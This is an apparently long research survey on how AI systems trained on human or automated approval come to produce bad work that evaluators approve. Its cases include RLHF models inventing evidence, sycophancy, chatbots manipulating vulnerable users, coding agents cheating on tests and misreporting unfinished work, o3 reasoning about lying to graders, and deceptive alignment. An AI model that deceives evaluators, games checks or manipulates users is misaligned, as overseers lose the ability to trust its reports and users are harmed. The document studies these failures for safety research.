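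An agent that looks only for arguments in favour can do a lot of damage even when its overseer is careful. Suppose the owner sees through 98% of the bad arguments for dropping his buildings insurance. If the assistant gives him one at random, it has a 2% chance of persuading him. If it drafts 200 and can predict his reaction to each, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one that persuades him, provided his mistakes are independent.

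A reader asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't ask how much he would approve of an action if he had thought of it himself. The reader accepted that the overseer would sometimes approve of something harmful, but argued that he would make the same mistakes if he made every decision alone. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions for themselves usually understand why those decisions work. The exceptions, he said, are decisions found by luck or by a very powerful search, and he considered such a search dangerous for the same reason no matter who runs it.

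His illustration was an AI that protects a computer network and gets a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, and disables the detectors. The owner would be safer if he rewarded only the defences he understood, but he would give up any defence that works for reasons he doesn't understand. If he rewards whatever has worked in the past, he can't tell a network that nobody attacked from one whose detectors no longer work.

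Christiano conceded that people can't do without the rule "things like this have worked before", and that it can bring the danger back even when the overseer rates each action in advance. The reader pointed out that a person working alone could make the same mistake if one of their changes happened to blind the detector and they then made more like it. That is true, but the risk depends heavily on how many changes are considered. If one change in 10,000 blinds the detector, someone who tries five has about one chance in 2,000 of finding one that does. A system that considers 100,000 changes will almost certainly come across one, and that change may look like the best defence because the alarms stop.

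*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes a way to make harmful choices less likely when the overseer can't tell them from good ones. An agent that finds many plans its overseer likes may settle on any of them, including a bad one, so the proposal also rewards it for spreading its choices across many well-rated plans. Christiano replied that this helps only if bad plans are rare among those that look good, and they may be the common ones. Suppose a plan for the bills involves six decisions with ten options each, and only two options per decision are compatible with a sound plan to save 20%. That allows 64 sound plans. If the assistant can instead reach the target on paper with one decision, say by counting a one-off refund as a permanent saving, any option will do for the other five. That allows 100,000 plans, and an assistant that spread its choices evenly would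 pick a sound one less than once in 1,500 times.

A reader pointed out to Christiano a further limit of watching the agent's thoughts. The overseer would presumably look for thoughts about how to fool him, but the agent may not have any. Training might have favoured an unrelated line of thought only because it happens to set off a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Another researcher replied that an overseer could inspect successive versions of the model during training and go back to the point before the flaw appeared. He also expected the training process to be much less cunning than the model, and so less dangerous. The objection still matters for Christiano's 2017 argument, since a system in which no part considers an action because it is manipulative never checks whether the user would object to the manipulation.

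### The assistant that converts its user

An overseer may know everything the system knows and still approve of something he shouldn't. In one discussion of Christiano's idea, a participant imagined asking an AI to help him survive. One of the things the AI does is convert him to a religion, because a church would give him a support group and improve his chances. The overseer, a different person, approves because he regards religious teaching as education, or wrongly thinks the user does. The AI is trying to help and may not have lied to anyone.

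The discussion began with the claim that manipulation isn't a natural category. People often influence one another in subtle ways while believing they are only being helpful, and an AI might do the same openly, like a messiah. Christiano replied that what the AI thinks it is doing doesn't matter. He mainly wants corrigibility to exclude an AI optimising its behaviour to have some effect on the human.

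His opponent thought this was impossible to obey. Someone keeping an infant alive in the wilderness can't avoid shaping the child in countless other ways, and an AI that seeks approval now will also shape its user in ways that the approval doesn't determine. Christiano answered that a rule to take the action with the highest expected rating leaves nothing undetermined. Strictly speaking, he was right. But suppose two plans for the user's survival have predicted ratings of 0.912 and 0.911, and only the higher-rated one leads to the user's religious conversion. Under this rule, the user's religion then depends on a 0.001 difference that nobody intended as a judgment about religion.

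Another participant tried to judge corrigibility by what the user had asked for. An AI that disconnects its off switch because its user told it to is still corrigible, but one that does so because the user asked it to keep him safe isn't. The conversion looks like a failure by that test, but it interferes with the user's thinking rather than with a switch. The participant wasn't sure how to count that, and allowed that the whole notion might be ill-defined.

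The case also makes it harder to say what counts as a mislabelled action. The cancelled insurance is bad by the owner's own standards, and he would say so if he knew what he had lost. The convert can know everything the AI did and still be grateful for it, because his standards have changed. Whether the overseer made a mistake therefore depends on whether we use the man's standards from before or after his conversion.

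Wei Dai regards such cases as part of a larger problem, and distinguishes accidental harm that an AI does to human values from intentional harm. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and he sees no reason why human values should be different. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations. A well-meaning AI could push them out of that range by giving them power faster than they can mature morally, or by inventing pleasures they can't resist. If it tries to work out what people like most, it may in effect be searching for the cases where their judgement fails. If people ask it for moral arguments, it might even produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

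Other people's AIs may also try to change a user's values for their owners' benefit. Wei Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage here, because an AI learning to convert people can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values, while an AI learning to protect them has no comparable test for telling manipulation from useful discussion. A user could defend himself by cutting off all contact with the outside world, but this would greatly hinder his moral growth. The household assistant could be perfectly corrigible and still let the owner read a rival firm's very persuasive case for going uninsured.

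One researcher replied that people have explicit reasoning as well as gut reactions and should be able to notice when they are out of their depth. Wei Dai agreed that this gives some protection, but cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where other people had already overcome it. Another reply was that an AI could be corrigible by an idealised version of people, or by people in some safe environment, rather than by people as they are. Wei Dai doubted that even idealised people would be perfectly safe.

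### Whether anyone can define manipulation

If designers could define manipulation exactly, they could tell a system to avoid it and wouldn't need to rely on an overseer to recognise it. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that an exact definition is probably impossible. He doubts that manipulation has what Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful system optimises against it.

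Byrnes's explanation begins with how people use the word "manipulation". If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob manipulated him, because they trace the act back to Bob's free will. Byrnes thinks this treats a person's will as uncaused, when everyone's desires depend on biology and circumstances. The better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask which of their choices were really their own. People also call the same sort of influence "counsel" when they like the result and "manipulation" when they don't.

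One of the replacements Byrnes then considers is to compare what a person wants after dealing with the AI with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, and to penalise any difference. Max Harms, who proposed this as a stopgap, acknowledged that it would discourage even talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant to penalise only changes in people's ultimate values, so the AI could still tell someone that a shop was closed.

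Another possible test for telling counsel from manipulation is whether the influence moves a person towards or away from the conclusion they would reach with unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, and he has no idea how to train a system to care about that result.

He finds it more natural to require that the AI inform people while remaining indifferent to what they end up wanting. This fits Christiano's reply about the messiah. But Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover difficult truths and explain them, and that nobody can explain something strange and new without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and plans how to correct the confusion. The teacher is optimising the pupil's beliefs, and the pupil's desires will change along with them.

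Byrnes also considers a system that learns which interactions people judge to be good. He is designing motivations for a brain-like AI and does not discuss language models. His system would learn to respect people's judgement, but it would also have some desire about the state of the world. He fears that it would gradually shift people's judgement until they allowed what it wanted, while thinking of this as helpful advice.

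Wentworth replied that a usable definition of non-manipulation probably exists. A general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, he argued, and the parts working on them mustn't overwrite one another's goals, or it couldn't finish anything complicated. He concluded that any strong AI must contain some working form of non-manipulation between its own parts. He called this argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what that form is. Byrnes answered that the human mind isn't really made of separate modules, and that a person drying a sweater for an evening out keeps the evening in mind the whole time.

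Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, accepted that the line isn't sharp but thought human judgement could draw it well enough. A user could tell an instruction-following AI not to do anything he would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. Herd allowed that an AI which only partly wanted to avoid manipulation, and also partly wanted a future full of pink ponies, might manipulate the user a little to produce a lot of ponies. Another commenter was more pessimistic, and thought such an AI might arrange matters so that the user never objected to any single step, although anyone who saw the whole sequence in advance would call it severe manipulation. It could even steer him away from asking the question that would expose it. Herd thought that an AI which cared more about following instructions than about ponies wouldn't do this, and that a user whom it had honestly persuaded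 to want ponies would probably be happy with them.

The dispute matters less for mistakes about facts than for changes in what people want. If a user believes a payment is for an old subscription when it is for his insurance, a system can identify the mistake without a theory of free will. It has to compare his beliefs with the information it has and tell him about any difference he would care about. Training a system to do this is also hard, because his approval can't reward it for correcting a mistake that nobody ever discovers.

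## Whether trained models learn to get bad work approved

An experimenter who trains a model on people's verdicts can measure how much bad work those people approve before and after the training. The figure that matters to a user is the share of all outputs that are both bad and approved. Suppose the household assistant proposes 100 plans, 40 of them bad, and the owner approves 10 of the bad ones. If 40 plans are still bad after further training but he approves 20 of them, twice as much harm gets past him. If 60 are bad and he still approves only 10 of them, the assistant has become worse at its job, but no more harm gets past him.

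The false pass rate can mislead on its own. If the owner approves 10 of 40 bad plans before training and 9 of 15 after it, his false pass rate rises from 25% to 60%, even though slightly less harm reaches the household. The rate rises because the remaining mistakes are the hardest to spot. A useful study therefore has to report both how often the model is right and how often people approve its mistakes.

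### Raters with three minutes or ten

Wen and colleagues reported the first clear result with real evaluators. They tested two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

One model answered questions about long passages. It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

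Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

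Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had up to three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Each group judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing which came from the model after RLHF, and was paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False pass rate |
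|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

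These figures also give a rough estimate of how much more bad work was mislabelled as good. Every wrong verdict is either an approval of a wrong output or a rejection of a right one. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the rises in the approval rate and the rate of wrong verdicts. That comes to about 11, 8 and 14 more approved wrong outputs in every 100 outputs.

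The error rate rose for 71% of the evaluators in the first case, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests on them.

Before RLHF, bad arguments were often easy to spot. For example, one argument started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited better-looking evidence, some of it invented. On a question about open-access journals, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

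After RLHF, the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one pair, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the fault. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

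As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a correct reward, given only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The models were correct more often, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false pass rate rose much less than it had under the faulty rewards. How much reinforcement learning misleads people therefore depends on what is rewarded.

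The control is weaker for the questions than for the programs. For the questions, the control reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so the model wasn't trained to argue for it, and evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and reported being unsure. For the programs, both rewards depended on what the program did and differed only in the number of tests.

### The failed replication

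In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reporting "major bugs" in the original code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't rerun the other experiments, and they call their counter-evidence "not comprehensive" in the forum version of their critique.

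There is some reason to take the challenge seriously, because the original paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input but doesn't mention the passage. A model that couldn't read the passage would have had little chance of learning to answer better, and could have improved mainly by sounding more convincing. That would explain why correctness stayed flat and why the model invented evidence. But the list may just be incomplete, since Wen and colleagues also describe arguments that quote real fragments of the passage.

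The control can't settle the dispute, because it shows that the fault in the reward matters but not whether that fault came from people's weaknesses as judges or from a mistake in the set-up. Developers can correct a mistake in their code, whereas human weaknesses would affect almost any set of labels. Real people did approve more bad work from models whose training reward had overlooked errors, but it is uncertain whether ordinary RLHF on paid raters' verdicts has the same effect.

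*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support. It compares assistants before and after RLHF and counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading somebody with literally true statements. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating from evaluators, and all four kinds became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. Responses therefore became less honest as their ratings rose, but this doesn't show how much bad advice the evaluators approved, because an answer full of weasel words may still recommend the right product.

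### When the user is already mistaken

A rater with three minutes may not have time to find an error, but a user can also approve an error because he already believes it. If the owner writes, "I think that £31 is for an old subscription", he'll probably like a reply that agrees. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs, even wrong ones, *sycophancy*.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes it worse. They start from the e^(r/λ) formula for RLHF with a drift penalty, and write β for the strength of selection, 1/λ. Let p be the share of replies that endorse the user's mistake before training. Let A be the average value of e^(βr) among those replies, and C its average among the replies that correct him. After training, the share that endorse the mistake is

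pA / [pA + (1 − p)C].

Agreement therefore increases if A is larger than C and decreases if it is smaller. If A is twice C, a model that endorsed the owner's mistake 20% of the time will do so 33% of the time after training, while one that did so 1% of the time will reach only 2%. This optimisation amplifies a tendency the model already has, so a model that gives the correct facts with high probability, whatever the user believes, changes very little.

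When selection is weak, training increases agreement if agreeing replies get a higher average reward than corrections. When selection is strong, a few very high rewards can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections get 0 and 10% get 3. Corrections average 0.3, so weak selection increases agreement. But once β exceeds about 0.93, selection favours the corrections with a reward of 3 so strongly that agreement becomes rarer than before training.

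Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the raters, who can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But under the standard assumption about how raters choose, the average agreeing reply gets a reward about 0.1 lower than a correction, because the fawning reply's reward is low enough to outweigh the small advantage of the other nine.

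Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user above factual accuracy. They took general-knowledge questions and added pressure from the user to agree. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and says he thinks so but isn't sure. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

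That figure is approximate for two reasons. The researchers got the replies by instructing a model either to support the user or to be accurate, so the reward models may have been responding partly to a warmer style. Some of the questions also have no wrong answer, such as one about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue.

They then divided the questions by whether the reward model favoured agreement, and tried best-of-n with replies from a different language model. Drawing more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This result is nearly guaranteed mathematically, because the same reward model was used to divide the questions and to pick the replies. The more informative result is that the reward favoured correction on most of the questions. Stronger selection can thus increase mislabelled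 errors for some users while reducing errors for others, and the overall effect depends on what people ask. In a separate comparison across all the questions, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

### Training on users' own ratings

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat would tend to mark down a reply that corrects them, while an independent rater may know that the correction is right.

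In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

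Simple arithmetic shows how a model could learn to manipulate vulnerable users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users of either kind, while a manipulative reply gets one from 90% of vulnerable users but only 10% of the others. Manipulating everybody would lower the model's overall approval to about 12%, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it from 60% to 60.6%. A developer might not notice such a small change. For any one vulnerable user, though, manipulation raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 30 percentage points, and a training method that compares different replies to the same user would reward that whole difference.

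Spot checks wouldn't help much either. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable users altogether.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a system that optimises for mislabelled actions. The models concentrated their manipulation on users who mistakenly approved of it, whereas indiscriminate manipulation would mostly have annoyed users who marked it down. But the researchers had decided in advance that some simulated users would reward manipulation, so the experiment shows that models can learn to find such users if they exist, not how many real users are like them. Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen and colleagues. In their forum post, the critics treat feedback from users as importantly different from feedback from paid annotators, so Carroll can consistently report the effect with users and doubt the evidence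 for it with annotators.

OpenAI had a related failure with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an earlier explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had been using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

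Users probably approved some of these replies even though the replies harmed them. A user who angrily quit his job after ChatGPT encouraged him might well have given the reply a thumbs-up and a month later regretted quitting. However, OpenAI's explanation of the cause isn't experimental evidence, and OpenAI didn't estimate in either statement how many people approved advice that harmed them. The quick withdrawal shows that a developer can catch the problem when it affects ordinary conversations. A change that affected only 2% of users, as in Williams and Carroll's experiment, would be much harder to spot.

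### Work that is too long to check

In all these cases the evaluator could read the whole output, but a user who asks an AI to work on a software project for several hours may read only the summary at the end. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes one researcher's experience of such work, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

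In one case the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but left the program using the old ones and added no interruptions. The existing tests still passed, because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, the model said it hadn't.

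On another occasion, several copies of a model worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and one of them cheated blatantly. The researcher asked another model to describe the different approaches and merge them. That model didn't clearly flag the cheating, and the researcher wasted time tuning the result before asking about it. When asked, the model identified the cheating immediately. In a separate case, a model setting up some new computers reported the task as done even though the installation script had failed.

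On some sets of very hard tasks that couldn't be cleanly graded automatically, the researcher saw Opus 4.6 cheat "well over 50% of the time". This is one person's estimate and, according to the report, may not apply elsewhere. The researcher gives models unusually difficult work to do unsupervised for long periods, which probably makes cheating more common and easier to see. In many of the report's examples, it is unclear whether the model was cutting corners or couldn't do better.

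These observations include bad work that somebody accepted, at least for a while. But they don't show that training caused it, since the researcher couldn't compare the model with a version from before the training. The report's explanation is that developers grade hard-to-check tasks badly during reinforcement learning, and so reward work that looks finished. This is plausible, and the report presents it as an expectation.

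The researcher observed that runs that cheated and overstated their results achieved less but looked better to the AI models that reviewed them. This matters because the researcher sometimes had several models attempt the same task and let a reviewer choose the best attempt. If each attempt has a 25% chance of cheating, and cheating always looks better than honest work, a reviewer who picks the best-looking of four attempts will pick one that cheated 68% of the time.

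A more systematic figure comes from Anthropic's system card (its report on tests of the model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. According to Redwood Research, the model cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. If one in ten of an owner's jobs is impossible, a model with that rate would fake success on about one job in 50. The figure counts attempts to cheat and doesn't show how many of them a user would mislabel as successes.

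Neither figure is the rate at which AI systems cheat in ordinary use. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes the same point about earlier cases from the research organisation METR, in which leading models exploited their tests. It treats these cases as examples from particular tasks, "not prevalence estimates".

The Redwood report estimates a roughly 70% chance that these problems will be much less severe within a year on work of comparable difficulty, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. It predicts that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. If that is right, the problem will become rarer except where users can't notice it.

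### One wrong label about tax

The same thing can happen with no person in the loop and no change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improved their own instructions. In the main setup, one language model reviewed contracts from written instructions, and another judged its answers against stored labels. An optimiser, also a language model, rewrote the instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored best.

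The stored labels came from human contract reviewers, but the program that imported them had a bug. It marked a clause as acceptable whenever the record lacked a certain piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that local law required, and the program labelled it compliant. When the contract-reviewing model correctly pointed out the omission, the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm.

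The optimiser then counted the correct warning as an error and deleted the tax rules from the instructions, and the score went up. The wrong label on one agreement had removed a protection that applied to every contract the system would review.

In this case, the system became worse where the label was wrong. Before the optimisation, the bad label produced one wrong mark on a test, but afterwards the system was likely to pass other agreements with the same omission. Wahi doesn't report how many real contracts this affected, if any.

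In another of his cases, the score improved without any increase in harm. The optimiser found that the judge favoured explanations with certain keywords, and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became neither better nor worse at finding faulty clauses. (The two percentages are hard to compare because they probably cover different cases. No set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both, and Wahi's compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each.) Wahi's follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats the keywords as evidence of exploitation and the tax rules as evidence of real decline, but offers neither as a controlled estimate of how optimisation affects quality.

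In one incident, an early prototype rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser replaced its scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it gave every piece of code the default score of 3. Because human experts also tended to give middling scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the placeholder as its best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

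In the roughly 50 rounds of optimisation that Wahi reports, automatic checks rejected or reversed changes 13 times, six of them simply because the change had lowered the pass rate. The checks detected no problem in most rounds. Wahi was the sole author, most of his test sets were small, and he ran each evaluation only once. His report is good evidence that an optimiser can turn a labelling error into a general fault, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

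### Results that would count against the effect

A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that training hasn't taught a model to get bad work approved, because people don't complain about mistakes they don't notice. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs by hand can be fooled in the same way as their raters.

A larger version of Chandna and colleagues' replication would be much more informative if it used a realistic set-up, in which the model is given everything it needs, and trained against several reward models based on human verdicts. Experts with plenty of time would then check the outputs that ordinary evaluators had approved. If ratings rose while the share of outputs that were both wrong and approved stayed the same or fell, that would be strong evidence that ordinary RLHF doesn't have this effect. One failed replication in one set-up is only weak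 evidence for that conclusion.

When a chatbot is trained on user feedback, it matters which users receive its bad advice. Suppose a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations. If the rate is the same for users who would object and users who would be fooled by it, the chatbot is making ordinary mistakes. If the rate is 0.2% for the first group and 20% for the second, training has probably taught it to tell the two groups apart. Williams and Carroll found the second pattern with simulated users. Their result would matter much less if a study of real users found the first.

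On long tasks, a model may do poor work simply because the task is too hard, so these tasks need a different test. Researchers could train two copies of the same household assistant, one with reviewers who never examine insurance and the other with reviewers who never examine pension contributions. If training steers models towards bad work that reviewers fail to mark as bad, the first copy should come to neglect insurance and the second to neglect pensions. If both copies made the same mistakes equally often, the reviewers' blind spots would not be the cause, however bad the work was.

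## Whether the system aims at the errors or is only selected for them

Suppose the company runs this experiment, and each copy comes to neglect the subject its reviewers never examined, insurance for one and pensions for the other. The reviewers' blind spots must then have caused the neglect. But the result doesn't show whether either copy has any idea what its reviewers miss.

### Three explanations for one cancellation

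The assistant may only have *habits that happen to pass*. Training rewarded it for stopping payments that no recent email mentions and for describing them confidently, so it keeps doing both. Shah, Varma and colleagues give a harmless example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They showed a language model ten dialogues in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Asking a question first had been right in all ten dialogues.

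Alternatively, the assistant may have a *model of its evaluator* and use it to choose actions. It would predict that the owner will mistake the £31 for an old subscription, and propose the cancellation partly for that reason. The evaluation simulator, which reports whatever the evaluator would believe, is one such system.

Or the assistant may want *approval as a means to some further end*. For example, it might want to keep its access to the family's accounts and have worked out that the company replaces assistants with low ratings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that learns enough about its training objective to pursue it as a means, without adopting it as its own. Such an assistant also has to predict the owner's verdicts, but it would stop caring about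 them once they no longer affected its access.

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to explain why behaviour alone can't show whether a system is optimising. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the designer who searched for a way to do that. Whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal process, and systems with different processes can behave identically. An assistant whose owner never recognises its harmful proposals as harmful may seem to be aiming at what he misses, when training has merely shaped it to produce such proposals.

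More observation under the same conditions doesn't help. In another of their examples, an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its record in those mazes will be perfect either way. Finding out which requires a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

### When somebody else checks the list

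The difference matters most when the evaluator changes. Suppose the assistant proposes 20 harmful cancellations a month, and the owner misses 12 because he doesn't recognise the company names. His sister, who knows all the companies but never opens attachments, then takes over the Sunday list. If the assistant only has habits, it will keep listing the same payments in the same confident tone, and she may miss two of the 20. If it models its evaluator and learns that she now checks the list, it can move the damaging details into an attachment, and she may miss 12 or more.

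If the company later trains the assistant on her verdicts, even the assistant with habits will drift towards attachments. The two assistants therefore differ in whether they adapt before any new training.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a simulated world. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent didn't adapt. It kept following the bot and lost more and more points, even though its inputs included its past reward. It had evidently learned to follow its partner rather than to seek reward. This kind of failure is harmful but easy to notice.

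A habit is harder to recognise when it depends on circumstances. Williams and Carroll's models manipulated only the vulnerable users. That pattern could come from judging each person's weaknesses, or from a rule such as "flatter anyone who mentions feeling lonely". A good test therefore needs an evaluator with a weakness that training has never rewarded the model for exploiting.

Researchers could move the blind spot by giving the assistant an accurate description of the sister and checking whether its harmful proposals move into attachments. With less work, they could run the same job twice, telling the assistant in one run that a specialist will read every policy and in the other that nobody will read past the summary. But an honest assistant might also behave differently in the two runs. If it hears that an insurance specialist will check its work, it may infer that the owner cares a great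 deal about insurance and take more care over it for his sake.

Researchers could also check whether what the assistant tells the owner matches what it represents internally. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. If a probe finds that the assistant represents the £31 as insurance while its list reads "unused legacy subscription", ignorance doesn't explain the error, but a habit of using that phrase might. To rule this out, researchers could suppress the internal activity that represents the owner's likely reaction and see whether the misleading description goes away.

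None of these tests distinguishes an assistant that aims for approval for its own sake from one that aims for it as a means to something else. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep the same evaluator and change what approval leads to.

### What models write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of them write about how their work will be marked. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI that included versions of OpenAI's o3 model. In March 2026, OpenAI examined the same training run in more detail, looking at a stage in which o3 was being trained for capability, before any safety training.

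The model wrote that it might be in an alignment test on 2% of such tests at the start of this stage and 20.6% by the end, although it wasn't training on alignment tasks. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. On both kinds of test, the model wrote more about graders and oversight in general. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this increase, because on one task such remarks became more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

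Some of this reasoning is about what an evaluator will miss. On an impossible programming task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch how it had got round the requirements. In another case, it had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned that the board couldn't check, "So we can lie", but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

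A habit of sounding confident would not produce such passages, but they don't establish why the model acted as it did. In the survey task, reasoning about oversight increased over training, while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. OpenAI concluded that one couldn't tell directly from the written reasoning why the model took a misaligned action. The model also used odd terms for whoever was judging it, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which researchers found only after a lot of reading by hand.

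It is also hard to interpret a model's not writing about oversight. On a task that tempted it to falsify safety records, the released version of OpenAI's o3 wrote about oversight in 2.7% of samples, compared with 54.9% before its later training. Its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or just not to write the old reasons down. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which.

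### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Experimenters can change a model's beliefs and watch what it does, rather than rely on its explanations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a small example from a late version of o3, again without safety training. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the model increasingly favouring hints about reward over direct instructions as training progressed.

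Putting hints in a prompt is an unreliable way to test a model, because the model may suspect it is being tested. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward it for doing so. Anyone who saw only its answer would have concluded that it was loyal to the users.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of generated documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These described an imaginary world in which an OpenAI grader rewards a certain style of code. They never described how AI models respond, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

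Teaching a model that one party prefers a style wasn't enough to show whose approval it optimised for. In early trials, a model meant to favour OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required one style of code, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted that style to please them. The researchers solved this by giving two parties opposite preferences. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. A model that optimised only for users' approval would show a gap in the users' favour.

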